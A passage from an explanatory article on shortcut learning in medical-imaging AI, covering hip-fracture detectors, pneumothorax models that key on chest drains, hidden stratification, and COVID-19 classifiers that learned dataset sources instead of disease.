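Only 572 of the 17,587 training images were labeled as showing a fracture, and Badgeley and colleagues suggest that this shortage may have contributed to the model's reliance on other variables. They also cite work in which a classifier for enlarged hearts stopped improving after about 200 positive examples. That is only weak evidence that 572 fractures were enough, because an enlarged heart takes up much of a chest X-ray, while a fracture may be a faint line.

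The researchers chose this simple design to compare many models quickly, not to build the best one. Their experiment shows that a model can reach an AUC of 0.78 with almost no ability to detect a fracture, but not that a network capable of detecting fractures would use information about the scanner instead.

### A detector that passed the matched test

*Detecting hip fractures with radiologist-level performance using deep neural networks* (Gale, Carneiro and colleagues, 2017) had already described a much stronger detector, developed using a decade of pelvic X-rays from the Royal Adelaide Hospital in Australia. One network located each hip and cropped the image around it, and another detected fractures in the crop. The AUC was 0.994 on 3,354 test images, 348 of them with fractures.

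Badgeley and colleagues applied their matching procedure to this model's results. The AUC was 0.99 whether the healthy images were randomly chosen or matched.

| | Mount Sinai model | Adelaide model |
|---|---|---|
| Fracture images available for training | 572 | About 4,900 |
| Input | Whole X-ray, 299 × 299 pixels | One hip, 1,024 × 1,024 pixels |
| What the developers trained | A logistic regression on ten components | A 172-layer network |
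| Source of labels | Software applied to reports | Surgical records and reports, with checks by a radiologist |
| Test patients | Emergency, ward and outpatient | Emergency only |
| AUC, random healthy images | 0.77 | 0.99 |
| AUC, closest matching | 0.52 | 0.99 |

The Adelaide result has a gap because the researchers had fewer variables to match on. *Validation and algorithmic audit of a deep learning system* (Oakden-Rayner, Gale and colleagues, 2022), a later study of the detector, reports that the hospital's data didn't include scanner models. The matching could therefore hardly have controlled for the scanner, which was the easiest variable to detect at Mount Sinai.

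Gale and colleagues made two images from each X-ray, one per hip, and kept each patient's images in the same set. Most broken hips in the test set were therefore paired with a healthy hip from the same patient, scanner and exposure. A model that used only facts about the patient or the scanner would have to give both hips the same score.

Imagine that such a model could identify every patient with a fracture, and that all 348 broken hips had a healthy partner in the test set. It would rank the broken hips above all 2,658 hips of uninjured patients, but it would do no better than chance against the 348 partners. Its AUC would be

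(2,658 + ½ × 348) / 3,006 = 0.942

Some partners were probably missing, because the developers excluded hips with metal implants. But about nine in ten would have to be missing for this imaginary model to reach 0.994, so the Adelaide detector must have used something that differs between a patient's two hips. The break is the obvious candidate, although the position of the injured leg could also have helped.

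The two models differ in so many ways that nobody can say which difference mattered most. But Gale and colleagues tried networks pre-trained on other images, which required shrinking the X-rays, and these had an AUC only 0.035 lower than that of their final network. Pre-training and low resolution alone are therefore unlikely to explain the failure at Mount Sinai. *Automatic Hip Fracture Identification and Functional Subclassification with Deep Learning* (2019) also describes a detector that worked on cropped hips and had an accuracy of 93.8%, despite what Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call a smaller dataset and reduced image resolution.

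### The fractures it missed

A model can detect the right thing and still do worse on the cases where doctors most need help. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) reports the Adelaide detector's sensitivity on 643 fractures, sorted by location and appearance. Sensitivity was 0.981 overall, but 0.900 for the 38 subtle fractures and 0.911 for the 81 cervical ones, which cross the neck of the thigh bone. It was 0.996 or higher for fractures in which the bone had shifted moderately or severely.

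The detector missed about 12 fractures, including about four subtle and seven cervical ones (some may have been both). Doctors also tend to miss subtle fractures on a first X-ray, so software would be most valuable for finding these. Some newer research targets such cases. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Development and Validation of a Deep Learning System*, evaluated a model for breaks in the neck of the thigh bone where the pieces have not moved apart. Han, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Development and validation of a deep learning-based automatic detection and classification model*, worked on grading these fractures with images from four Chinese hospitals.

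### The external test and the audit

The 2022 study compared the Adelaide detector with five radiologists on 200 fractures and 200 healthy hips. The detector's AUC was 0.994 and the radiologists' was 0.969. The scoring put the radiologists at a disadvantage because it counted "likely fracture, needs further imaging" as a missed fracture. When the researchers counted all uncertain answers as positive, the radiologists' AUC rose to 0.985.

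Oakden-Rayner and colleagues then tested the detector on 81 images from Stanford, 40 of them with fractures. The AUC was 0.980, so the detector ranked images with fractures above those without nearly as well as it had in Adelaide. But at the threshold chosen in Adelaide, 0.62, it missed ten of the 40 fractures, and sensitivity fell from 95.5% to 75.0%. The researchers judged this would make it unusable in the new hospital.

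To get sensitivity back above 95%, they had to lower the threshold to 0.0001, which reduced specificity from 100% to 87.8%. They chose the new threshold after looking at the Stanford results, so it could perform worse on other Stanford patients. The 75% sensitivity is based on only 40 fractures, so its 95% confidence interval is wide, at roughly 59% to 87%. Still, a hospital that looked only at the AUC would have missed the problem. The study doesn't establish why the scores shifted.

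The researchers also audited the detector, using a method that Liu, Glocker and colleagues set out in *The medical algorithmic audit* (2022). To find the worst mistakes a system might make, auditors test it on subgroups of patients and examine individual errors for patterns. The detector made ten errors on the 400 images, nine missed fractures and one false alarm, and a radiologist reviewed them all.

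Six of the 400 images showed bones with an unusual appearance, due to either severe deformities of the hip joint or Paget's disease, a disorder that changes the structure of bone. The detector got three of the six wrong, compared with 2.5% of all images. Six cases are too few for a reliable error rate, but Oakden-Rayner and colleagues say that an audit is meant to find possible dangers, not to prove a statistical effect.

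The detector also missed a fracture in which the bone had shifted so far that a person would consider it easy to spot. Saliency maps showed that the detector tended to focus on the inner edge of the neck of the thigh bone, part of a smooth curve called Shenton's line that radiologists also check for breaks. The maps rarely highlighted the outer edge, even where the bone was plainly broken. In the missed fracture, the displaced pieces happened to form a plausible unbroken curve along the inner edge, which may explain the miss. If the detector relied on that curve, it was using real evidence of fracture, but too little of it. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues caution against concluding much from a single error.

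## Collapsed lung: detecting the chest drain

A pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, occurs when air gets into the space between a lung and the chest wall and keeps the lung from fully expanding. It can follow an injury, an infection or a medical procedure, or occur spontaneously. Some patients only need observation, but according to *Chest X-ray in Emergency Radiology*, severe forms can lead to respiratory failure and circulatory collapse if untreated.

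A common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that a doctor inserts between the ribs to let the air out. The drain is easy to see on an X-ray. Patients usually have more X-rays while the drain is in place, and the reports often still mention the pneumothorax, so labelling software marks the images as positive. Hospital archives therefore contain many pneumothorax images from patients already being treated.

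Software would be most useful for patients who don't have a drain yet. In *Pneumothorax detection in chest radiographs* (2021), Rueckel, Huemmer and colleagues found that X-rays showing a pneumothorax at a Munich hospital waited an average of an hour and a half for a report, although an experienced radiologist needs only a minute or two to read one. A program could move urgent X-rays to the front of the queue. But if it detects the drain instead of the collapsed lung, it will put patients who have already been treated ahead of those who haven't.

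### What the error audit found

The best-known study of chest drains is in the same paper in which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues sorted missed hip fractures by type. They studied a network that Zech had trained on ChestX-ray14 to reproduce CheXNet, the research model behind the pneumonia experiments. A radiologist reviewed the network's false alarms and missed cases and noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The radiologist then checked the pneumothorax images in the test set and found a drain in 80% of them.

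| Pneumothorax images | AUC | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.87 | – |
| With a drain | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Without a drain | 0.77 | 0.60 |

The positive predictive value is the share of flagged images that really show the disease. It exaggerates the problem here because, unlike the AUC, it depends on how many cases there are to find. If the same false alarms count against both groups, the value would fall from 0.90 to about 0.69 even for a network equally sensitive to both, because there are only a quarter as many cases without a drain as with one.

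The published AUCs don't quite fit the 80% figure, and the paper doesn't explain the mismatch. If all three AUCs use the same healthy images, the overall AUC should be the average of the other two, weighted by the number of cases. That would be 0.91, but the reported value is 0.87, which would require drains in about 59% of the cases. The share is 63% in later labels for the official ChestX-ray14 test set, used in *Look What the Probes Dragged In!* (Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues, 2026). The mismatch affects the estimate of how common the problem is in this collection, but not the gap between 0.94 and 0.77.

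### Hidden stratification

Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call the general problem hidden stratification, in which a model performs poorly on an unlabelled subgroup and the average score conceals it. Suppose 80 of 100 patients with a pneumothorax have a drain. A network that detects the pneumothorax in 76 of those 80 patients but only 8 of the other 20 has an overall sensitivity of 84%, even though it misses 12 of the 20 patients without a drain.

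Even without a shortcut, a model can perform badly on a subgroup because the subgroup is rare, its labels are poor, or its signs are subtle, as with the hip fractures.

Developers can label the subgroups in advance, which Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call schema completion. The researchers tried this on a public collection of bone X-rays whose only labels were "normal" and "abnormal". The model's AUC was 0.91 overall, but 0.98 for images with metal implants and 0.76 for those with degenerative joint disease. This method only finds subgroups that somebody thought to label, so it can miss the traces that a new treatment leaves on images.

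In error auditing, the auditor looks for patterns in the model's mistakes, which is how the radiologist found the drains. This takes less labelling, because the auditor only has to measure subgroups that look suspicious. But the pattern is hard to notice if a dangerous kind of case appears only once or twice among the errors.

Software can do part of the search. The researchers used a standard clustering method to group pneumothorax images for which the network computed similar numbers just before its final prediction. They compared a cluster where the network made many errors with one where it made few. Drains appeared in 17% of the images in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The same method did not work on the bone X-rays, where the two clusters contained almost the same share of implants (29% and 26%). Even when clustering works, a person has to look at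 the images to find out what separates the groups.

### The same gap at Stanford

Jiménez-Sánchez, Juodelyte and colleagues (2022), in *Detecting Shortcuts in Medical Images*, repeated the test with a network trained on CheXpert. Two data science students with no experience of medical images learned what drains look like and labelled X-rays until they had 300 pneumothorax images with drains. The researchers also tested the network on NIH images, using the earlier radiologist's drain labels. Each test set had 300 images with a pneumothorax and 300 without. These are the AUCs after training on 24,000 images:

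| Pneumothorax images in the test set | CheXpert | NIH |
|---|---|---|
| All with drains | 0.847 | 0.811 |
| Half with drains | 0.810 | 0.744 |
| None with drains | 0.767 | 0.655 |

More training data raised the scores but narrowed the gap between the top and bottom rows only slightly. With 4,000 training images, the gap was 0.104 on CheXpert and 0.171 on the NIH images. With six times as many, it was still 0.080 and 0.156.

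The NIH column gives results from an external test. A developer who tested only on pneumothorax images with drains would have reported 0.811 at a new hospital, but the figure for patients without drains was 0.655.

### Are the cases without drains just harder to see?

A gap in performance between patients with and without chest drains doesn't prove that a network uses the drain. Doctors are more likely to drain a large pneumothorax than a small one, so the cases without drains could be smaller and harder to detect. A network that used only the lungs would then have the same gap, and a radiologist might too.

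Images with a drain but no pneumothorax can distinguish between these explanations. They are not hard to find, because doctors also use drains to remove fluid and often leave one in after the lung has re-expanded. The table compares a hypothetical network that detects only drains with one that examines only the lungs and has difficulty detecting small pneumothoraces.

| Pneumothorax images | Healthy images | AUC if it detects only drains | AUC if it examines only the lungs |
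|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | Without a drain | 1.0 | High |
| Without a drain | Without a drain | 0.5 | Lower |
| With a drain | With a drain | 0.5 | High |
| Without a drain | With a drain | 0.0 | Lower |

The top two rows can look alike for both networks, since a real detector would use the drain only part of the time. The bottom two rows distinguish the two networks. Jiménez-Sánchez and colleagues could measure only the top two because none of their healthy images showed a drain.

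Rueckel and colleagues had the images for all four comparisons. They collected 3,062 X-rays of patients lying on their backs and annotated each for chest tubes and for the size of any pneumothorax. Of the 2,302 images without a pneumothorax, 293 had a tube.

One of the networks, Algorithm 1, had an AUC of 0.767 for the cases with tubes and 0.601 for those without. The size of the pneumothorax did not explain this difference. Among patients with a pneumothorax on one side, it was small (less than 1 cm wide) in 40% of those with a tube and 41% of those without. Large pneumothoraces (over 2 cm) were slightly more common without a tube (32%) than with one (28%).

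Tubes in patients without a collapsed lung provided more direct evidence. The AUCs fell as the share of these patients' images with tubes rose, as we would expect if a tube raises the score whether or not the lung has collapsed. Rueckel and colleagues found that in some subgroups, tubes could leave networks trained only on public images and report labels unable to distinguish patients with a collapsed lung from those without one.

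*Clinically focused multi-cohort benchmarking as a tool for external validation* also found that CheXNet did poorly on pneumothoraces of every size when there was no tube, and better as the share of cases with tubes increased. Its images probably overlap with those from Munich, so the result is not fully independent confirmation. *Impact of Confounding Thoracic Tubes and Pleural Dehiscence Extent*, the study that first assembled the Munich collection, had 1,652 X-rays with a pneumothorax and 4,782 without.

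A network could be responding to other signs of severe illness or recent surgery in patients with chest drains, rather than to the drain itself. But the size comparison and the results from healthy patients with drains together make it hard to argue that the network does worse on cases without drains only because they are harder to detect.

### Showing the network where to look

Rueckel and colleagues tested whether a network would rely less on tubes if its training data marked the pneumothorax. People outlined the air in the images, and the network learned to locate a pneumothorax as well as detect it. Algorithm 1 had outlines for about half of its positive training images, and Algorithm 2 had them for all.

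| Cases with a pneumothorax on one side | Algorithm 1 | Algorithm 2 |
|---|---|---|
| With a tube | 0.767 | 0.892 |
| Without a tube | 0.601 | 0.831 |
| All | 0.726 | 0.877 |

The gap shrank from 0.166 to 0.061. For a pneumothorax wider than 1 cm, tubes no longer made a statistically significant difference to Algorithm 2's performance. It had also trained on fewer images in total, about 75,000 compared with 112,000.

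Algorithm 2's better results can't be attributed to the outlines alone, because its training data also included X-rays from several clinics, and 3.4% of it came from the Munich hospital that supplied the test images. The Munich training images included patients with a tube but no pneumothorax and patients with a pneumothorax but no tube, which would weaken the shortcut even without outlines. Several of the researchers worked for Siemens Healthineers, which makes X-ray equipment, and both algorithms were internal prototypes.

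### Vision-language models

Newer models learn from X-rays paired with the full text of their reports instead of a short list of labels. Many follow the design of CLIP, a model that converts images and text into lists of numbers and learns to give matching pairs similar lists. Researchers can then test for pneumothorax, without training the model further, by checking whether an X-ray's list is closer to the one for "Chest Pneumothorax" or the one for "Chest No Findings".

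*Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays* (Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues, 2025) tested six such models on NIH images. Five scored 0.09 to 0.30 higher when the pneumothorax cases had drains. The score combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and adjusts for the number of cases, and on its scale 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

CXR-CLIP was the exception, although all six models did worse without drains according to the paper's abstract. Its lack of a gap is not a sign of robustness, because its AUC for pneumothorax on a different collection was 0.45, slightly worse than guessing.

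Pedersen and colleagues examined one of the six, MedCLIP, more closely. They kept its image network fixed and trained simple classifiers on the numbers it produced at 17 depths. The final classifier had an AUC of 0.840 for patients with drains and 0.812 for those without, a much smaller gap than in the earlier studies. Its probabilities were badly calibrated and too extreme, though calibration was slightly better for images with drains.

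The small gap is weak evidence that MedCLIP ignores drains. Pedersen and colleagues also divided the healthy images by drain, so they appear to have compared patients within two groups, one where everyone had a drain and one where nobody did. In either group, a drain can't help a model tell who has a pneumothorax. A more revealing test would compare patients who have a pneumothorax but no drain with healthy patients who have a drain, but the study doesn't report how often MedCLIP ranked those pairs correctly.

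The researchers also looked for shortcuts by tracking how the classifiers' confidence changed from one layer of the network to the next. They took the method from Boland, Tsaftaris and Dahdouh (2025), who added artificial shortcuts to medical images in *Preventing Shortcut Learning in Medical Image Analysis through Intermediate Layer Knowledge Distillation*. In that study, confidence rose in the later layers when the shortcut was confined to one place, such as a red square, and earlier when it was noise spread over the whole image. In MedCLIP, confidence on pneumothorax images rose late, which is consistent with the model using the drain. But it also rose for images without drains, and a pneumothorax is itself confined to one part of the image, so the pattern doesn't show whether the model used the drain or the pneumothorax.

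### Who labelled the drains?

The drain labels are a weak point in both MedCLIP studies. Human annotators had labelled drains only in the NIH pneumothorax images. Sourget and colleagues trained a network on those labels and used it to label the remaining images, and Pedersen and colleagues reused the results.

Pedersen and colleagues found that three of the five images they inspected had a visible drain but the label "no drain". Five images are too few to estimate an error rate. There may also be errors in the opposite direction. Of the 22,931 test images without a pneumothorax, 10,494 (46%) were automatically labelled as having a drain, whereas Rueckel and colleagues found tubes in 13% of theirs. The hospitals treat different patients, but a network trained only on pneumothorax images may well have mistaken other tubes and wires for drains.

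Other recent experiments depend on similar labels. In *From Clinical Intent to Clinical Model* (2026), a coding agent built a drain detector from the same human annotations. In a held-out test set, it found every drain and classified 97.1% of the images correctly. If that test set also contained only pneumothorax images, the result is little evidence of how the detector would perform on other patients. The paper also acknowledges that its labels may be noisy. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) was more cautious with CheXpert, discarding the images on which its drain classifier was uncertain. This reduces errors but also removes the images in which a drain is hard to see.

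### Finding the shortcut without drain labels

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations* (2026), Fel, Kowal and colleagues asked whether a language model could identify the shortcut from an image network's internals. Most of them worked at Goodfire, a company that studies how neural networks work internally.

They began with an extreme version of the problem. Their training set had 576 CheXpert images with both a pneumothorax and a drain, and 576 with neither, so the drain predicted the label perfectly. They trained a simple classifier on the output of a fixed image network, then tested it on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of pneumothorax and drain, present or absent. Accuracy in the worst of the four groups was 33.3%, compared with 56.0% for the same classifier trained on balanced data.

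The repair had several steps:

1. A second network broke down the image network's output into 12,288 features, each of which responds to a particular kind of visual pattern.
2. The researchers kept the 120 features that best separated images with and without a pneumothorax.
3. A language model, Claude Opus 5.5, described each feature and scored it from 0 to 10 for how likely it was to be something other than evidence of a collapsed lung.
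4. The researchers used the high-scoring features to work out which directions in the network's output carried the unwanted information.
5. They retrained the classifier with a penalty for relying on those directions.

The language model picked out features for drains, heart-monitor leads near the shoulders and printed text at the edge of the image. In several versions of the experiment, the repaired classifiers matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced training, even though the language model had no drain labels.

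The researchers still used drain labels elsewhere, both to balance the 600 images from which they worked out the directions in step 4 and to choose the settings that worked best. A hospital that didn't know about a shortcut could do neither. Matching 56% shows that the penalty reduced the classifier's reliance on drains, but 56% is only slightly better than tossing a coin, so it doesn't show that the classifier had become a useful detector. With 25 patients per group, one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points.

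### Products on the market

All of these failures come from research models or prototypes. *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) tested a commercial program, Annalise CXR, which checks chest X-rays for 124 findings. The vendor was studying its own product and its employees were among the authors, although Oakden-Rayner was also a co-author.

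The test used 2,557 X-ray studies, each read by three chest radiologists who could consult later scans. The AUC was 0.981 for simple pneumothorax and 0.997 for tension pneumothorax, the dangerous kind in which the trapped air pushes the heart and windpipe towards the other side. The researchers then excluded every patient with a drain and recalculated the AUC. They had decided beforehand that a fall of more than 0.05 would matter clinically, and the results ruled out a fall that large for both kinds.

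This is the right comparison for the patients who matter most, those without drains, and the result is far better than CheXNet's 0.77. But it is based on only 65 simple and 39 tension pneumothoraces. The test images also came from the same population as the training images, so the study doesn't show how well the product would work at a hospital whose images it wasn't trained on.

Seah and colleagues credit the product's training labels, which marked drains as a finding of their own. A network that has to report drains separately may be less likely to confuse them with a collapsed lung. Seah and colleagues have only circumstantial evidence for this. Of the subgroups they tested, the AUC fell most for patients who were not upright, the only subgroup without its own training label. But that drop could also be because a collapsed lung is harder to see when a patient is lying down.

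The study's counts imply that at least 169 of the X-ray exams showed a drain but no collapsed lung. The researchers did not report a separate false-alarm rate for these exams, which would have shown whether a drain alone causes the program to flag a collapsed lung.

The company's staff later tested how well the program detects other tubes. *Analysis of Line and Tube Detection Performance* (Tang, Seah and colleagues, 2023) reports AUCs above 0.99 for detecting breathing tubes, feeding tubes and catheters in large veins. The program was less accurate at judging whether a tube was in the right place, with AUCs between 0.86 and 0.91. The researchers calculated the placement AUCs only on images that contained the relevant tube, because the many images without one would have inflated the score.

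They also found a possible new case of hidden stratification. The program failed to flag ten poorly placed breathing tubes. All ten patients had a second device in the gullet: a feeding tube in nine cases and an endoscope in the other.

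## COVID-19: telling datasets apart

In the first COVID-19 training sets, the source of an image predicted its label almost perfectly. It was a more reliable guide than a chest drain is to a collapsed lung, because some patients have one without the other. X-rays of the new disease were scarce in early 2020, so many researchers combined two existing collections. They took positive images from GitHub-COVID, a public repository of X-rays from websites and the figures of scientific papers, and negative images from pre-pandemic archives such as ChestX-ray14.

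Many models also had to distinguish COVID-19 from other pneumonia, and one popular collection of pneumonia X-rays contained only children aged one to five. A model can separate those images from X-rays of adults with COVID-19 just by recognising children. Roberts, Driggs and colleagues (2020), in *Common pitfalls and recommendations for using machine learning to detect and prognosticate*, found the children's collection in 16 of the 61 papers they reviewed in detail. The papers commonly did not mention the patients' ages.

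### When the source gives the label

As with the pneumonia models, a program that uses only an image's source has an AUC of ½ + (a − b)/2, where a and b are the shares of diseased and healthy images, respectively, that come from one source. If one repository supplies every diseased image and no healthy ones, a is 1, b is 0, and the AUC is 1.0.

When a COVID-19 dataset takes all its positive images from one source and all its negatives from another, the confounding is as bad as it can be, and it is harder to repair than a difference in prevalence between hospitals. Mount Sinai and the NIH each had patients with and without pneumonia, so a model couldn't rank patients within either hospital just by identifying the hospital. In the COVID-19 dataset, neither source has both positive and negative patients to compare. Developers can't discard images until the disease rates match, because one source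 has no cases. Nor can they train the model to ignore the source, as Janizek and colleagues did with the X-ray view, because a score that carried no information about the source would carry none about the label.

### From 0.99 to 0.76

Alex DeGrave, Joseph Janizek and Su-In Lee of the University of Washington audited models of this kind in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*. *Nature Machine Intelligence* published the study in 2021, but the figures below come from the October 2020 preprint.

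The researchers had to build the models themselves. As DeGrave explained in Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, developers tend to publish instructions for making a model instead of the trained model, and because training involves chance, the same instructions can produce many different models. The team started with a typical design, varied it and eventually audited hundreds of versions. The findings are therefore about close copies of the published models.

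The main network was a DenseNet-121, a common design used in several COVID-19 papers, and had already been trained to classify everyday photographs. The researchers trained it further on one of two datasets and tested it on both. The first dataset combined ChestX-ray14 with GitHub-COVID, as the published models' training data did. The second combined two collections from the Valencia region of Spain, and the researchers expected it to be less confounded.

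| | NIH and GitHub | Valencia |
|---|---|---|
| Source of negative images | ChestX-ray14 (112,120 images) | PadChest (96,270 images) |
| Source of positive images | GitHub-COVID (408 images) | BIMCV-COVID-19+ (1,596 images) |
| AUC on the internal test | 0.992 | 0.995 |
| AUC on the other dataset | 0.76 | 0.70 |

About a quarter of the GitHub images were COVID-negative, so an image's source didn't perfectly predict its label. But a classifier using only the source would still reach an AUC above 0.999 on the first dataset, so the network's internal test AUC of 0.992 is no evidence that it used the lungs. The GitHub repository was also so small that each internal test included only about 40 of its images.

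DeGrave and colleagues write that the model lost half its performance on the external test. That is right if performance means the margin above chance, which fell from 0.49 to 0.26. The university's Allen School of computer science instead reported in a 2021 news article that the models' accuracy fell by half, which is a much larger claim.

The researchers tested other explanations for the drop. Large networks might be more prone to shortcuts, so they tried a smaller network and a logistic regression on 1,024 image features, but the gap did not shrink. The label might also mean something different in each dataset. Images in scientific papers probably show signs of COVID-19, whereas the Valencia labels came from laboratory tests, and an infected patient can have a normal X-ray. The researchers therefore counted a Valencia image as positive only if a radiologist had noted signs of COVID-19,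 but the gap remained.

*Challenges of AI driven diagnosis of chest X-rays transmitted through smart phones* cites a study by Pedrosa and colleagues in which scores were also high within a dataset and significantly lower across datasets.

### What the networks responded to

DeGrave and colleagues first looked for the shortcuts with saliency maps. Some maps highlighted the lungs, but many highlighted the side markers, whose style differed between the sources, or arrows that authors had drawn on images for their papers. The maps also highlighted the image edges, the diaphragm and the heart's outline, which radiologists don't routinely use to look for COVID-19. The researchers attribute this highlighting to differences in how patients were positioned and in the direction of the X-ray beam.

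A saliency map shows only where a cue is. To see what differed between the classes, the researchers trained two networks to convert images between them. Network G makes a negative image look positive, and network F does the reverse. Two more networks learn to distinguish converted images from real ones, and G and F learn to produce images that those networks misclassify. Training also penalises the difference between an original image x and F(G(x)), the same image after conversion to the other class and back, which discourages unnecessary changes.

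When a conversion network made an image look positive, it made the lungs more opaque, as COVID-19 does. The networks also often added or removed side markers and annotations, and changed the brightness of the borders. The COVID-19 classifiers usually assigned the converted images to the new class, so they must have responded to something the conversion changed. This test can't show whether that was the lungs or the markers, because both changed at once.

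Editing one feature at a time can separate the features' effects on the network's output. The researchers swapped the side markers between a positive and a negative image. They also moved the shoulders in a negative image to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in positive images. The preprint gives the network's output as log odds, the natural logarithm of p/(1 − p), which the table converts to probabilities (p).

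| Edit | Predicted probability before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Negative image receives the positive image's marker | 1 in a million | 50% |
| Positive image receives the negative image's marker | 99.995% | 98.8% |
| Shoulders in a negative image move to the top corners | 1 in 76,000 | 1 in 120 |

For comparison, the researchers pasted in 1,000 random patches of the same size. The p-values imply that about four of the 1,000 raised the output more than the positive marker did, and about four raised it more than the shoulders did. No random patch lowered the output for the positive image as much as the negative marker did.

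This is direct evidence that the networks used the markers and the patient's position. But each row describes a single published example, and only one of the three edits brought the network to the point of changing its answer. The network still gave the positive image with the wrong marker a probability near 99%, so it had other cues, either from the lungs or from elsewhere in the image.

### Why the Valencia data did not help

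The Valencia collections came from the same region and research team. Models trained on them did no better on the external test, where the AUC was 0.70.

The design explains much of this. All the positive images still came from one collection, BIMCV-COVID-19+, and all the negative ones from another, PadChest. PadChest came from a single hospital and BIMCV-COVID-19+ from several, and the two collections covered different periods. Front-to-back views made up 58.1% of the positive images and 4.7% of the negative ones. By the formula above, the view alone would give an AUC of 0.77.

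The Valencia experiment shows that choosing sources from the same region isn't enough. It doesn't test DeGrave and Janizek's recommendation that each hospital contribute both positive and negative images.

### When the external test contains the same shortcut

Even the external AUC of 0.76 may be too high. A shortcut raises the score on an external test if the model can recognise the cue there and the cue is still correlated with the disease. DeGrave and colleagues showed that networks can easily recognise such cues in external data. They trained networks to identify a patient's sex and the X-ray view, and the AUC was at least 0.949 on both the internal and external tests. If more men than women had COVID-19 in both datasets, a model could score higher on both by detecting sex.

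The second condition depends on the data. Front-to-back views were more common among the positive images in Valencia, but in the other dataset they made up 26% of the GitHub images and 40% of the NIH ones. A network that learned to rely on the view from the NIH and GitHub images would be misled on the Valencia images. The patient's position is a better candidate for a shared shortcut because it differed between positive and negative images in a similar way in both datasets.

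The researchers conclude that only a minority of the models' performance came from real signs of COVID-19. They reason that half of the performance disappeared on the external test and that shared shortcuts account for some of the rest. Nobody measured how much, so "minority" is a plausible inference.

An external test is more informative if its positive and negative images come from the same hospitals. Zhang, Griner and colleagues (2023), in *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts*, used three such test sets to compare two models. They trained one on COVIDx, a public collection released by the developers of COVID-Net, an early and widely known COVID-19 model. They trained the other on images from Henry Ford Health in Detroit, where the same hospitals had supplied both classes over the same eight months. These are the AUCs:

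| Trained on | Internal test | Wisconsin | Valencia region | MIDRC (many US and other institutions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COVIDx | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.57 |
| Henry Ford | 0.78 | 0.77 | 0.79 | 0.75 |

A developer who relied on the internal test would have chosen the COVIDx model, which did far worse on every other test. The Henry Ford result also suggests that 0.99 was not a realistic score for predicting a laboratory result from an X-ray.

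The COVIDx model's external scores are well below the 0.76 that DeGrave and colleagues found on their two-source Valencia dataset. Shared shortcuts in that dataset could explain the difference, although the two studies also used different training images. The Henry Ford model's steady performance is encouraging, but a shortcut such as detecting a portable scanner could in principle help it at every hospital.

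### A detector for contrast and sharpness

Side markers are easy to see once someone looks for them, but blacking them out does not remove differences in contrast and sharpness. Those differences come from the equipment and its processing software, and they affect the whole image, including the lungs.

Zhang and colleagues trained networks that respond to these differences alone, which they call shortcut detectives:

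1. They took 46,894 normal chest X-rays from one Boston hospital and split them at random into two equal groups.
2. They changed the contrast, or the sharpness, of every image in one group.
3. They trained a network to tell the groups apart. Since no image showed disease, the altered contrast or sharpness was the only useful cue.
4. They ran the network on the Henry Ford images to see whether it could tell patients with COVID-19 from those without. It should fail here, and the AUCs were between 0.47 and 0.56.
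5. They altered the contrast or sharpness of one class of the Henry Ford images and ran it again. It should now succeed, and it separated the classes perfectly.

Step 4 matters because COVID-19 also changes how the lungs look. A network that mistook the disease for a difference in contrast would have scored well above 0.5. The step assumes that the Henry Ford images are free of the shortcut. The researchers infer this from how the hospitals collected the images and from how consistently a model trained on them performed on external data.

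On COVIDx, the sharpness network had an AUC of 0.84 and the contrast network 0.81, although neither had been shown a case of COVID-19. On the Wisconsin, Valencia and MIDRC sets, the AUCs were between 0.45 and 0.56. So any model trained on COVIDx could have used contrast and sharpness as shortcuts. The study doesn't show how much the COVIDx model depended on them, because the collection may contain other shortcuts and each network detects only the kind of cue its makers suspected.

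Zhang and colleagues also ran the networks on real X-rays and on convincing synthetic ones from a generator called RoentGen. The contrast network told them apart with an AUC of 0.05, which is as informative as 0.95 because it ranked nearly every real-synthetic pair in reverse order. Using synthetic images to make up a shortage in one class could therefore create a new shortcut.

### What the review of the literature found

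Roberts and colleagues searched for papers and preprints from January to early October 2020 that used machine learning to diagnose COVID-19, or predict its course, from chest X-rays or CT scans.

| Stage of the review | Papers remaining |
|---|---|
| Initial search | 2,212 |
| After removing duplicates | 2,150 |
| After screening titles and abstracts | 415 |
| After reading the full text | 319 |
| After checking the documentation | 61 |

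The version of the review that Roberts and colleagues published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2021 includes 62 papers instead of 61. The detailed figures here are for the 61.

The researchers judged the risk of bias in four areas: the patients, the inputs to the model, the labels and the analysis. They rated 54 papers at high risk in at least one area, and the other seven at unclear risk in at least one. Only six papers had a low risk of bias in their choice of patients.

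Many of the faults came from public repositories that let anyone contribute images. Users couldn't confirm that the patients had COVID-19, and the same image could appear in several repositories. Images in scientific papers probably overrepresent severe or unusual cases, whereas a hospital would benefit most from software that detects the disease early.

Roberts and colleagues use the term "Frankenstein" datasets for image repositories that people combined and released under a new name. In one case, the makers merged several collections without realising that one already contained another. Copies of the same image can then end up in both the training and test sets, so a model can score well by memorising it.

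Testing was weak as well. In 47 of the 61 papers, the developers tested their model only on data from the same source as the training data. Thirteen papers reported an external test, but in one of them the test dataset included both collections used for training. Many papers also compared their model with the PCR test, the standard laboratory test for the virus, although the labels came from PCR results. Every disagreement with PCR therefore counted as the model's error, so the comparison couldn't show that a model was better than PCR.

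Roberts and colleagues concluded that none of the models was of potential clinical use. They assessed the models by reading papers, without running any of the models, and excluded 258 papers for poor documentation, including several from leading journals. Poor documentation prevents others from checking a model but doesn't prove that it fails, so the conclusion is better supported for the 61 papers they examined in detail. The review covers only work available by October 2020.

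They also suggest that anyone who claims their model detects COVID-19 specifically should test it on X-rays taken before the pandemic, where every positive result is a false alarm.

### Inspecting the images before training

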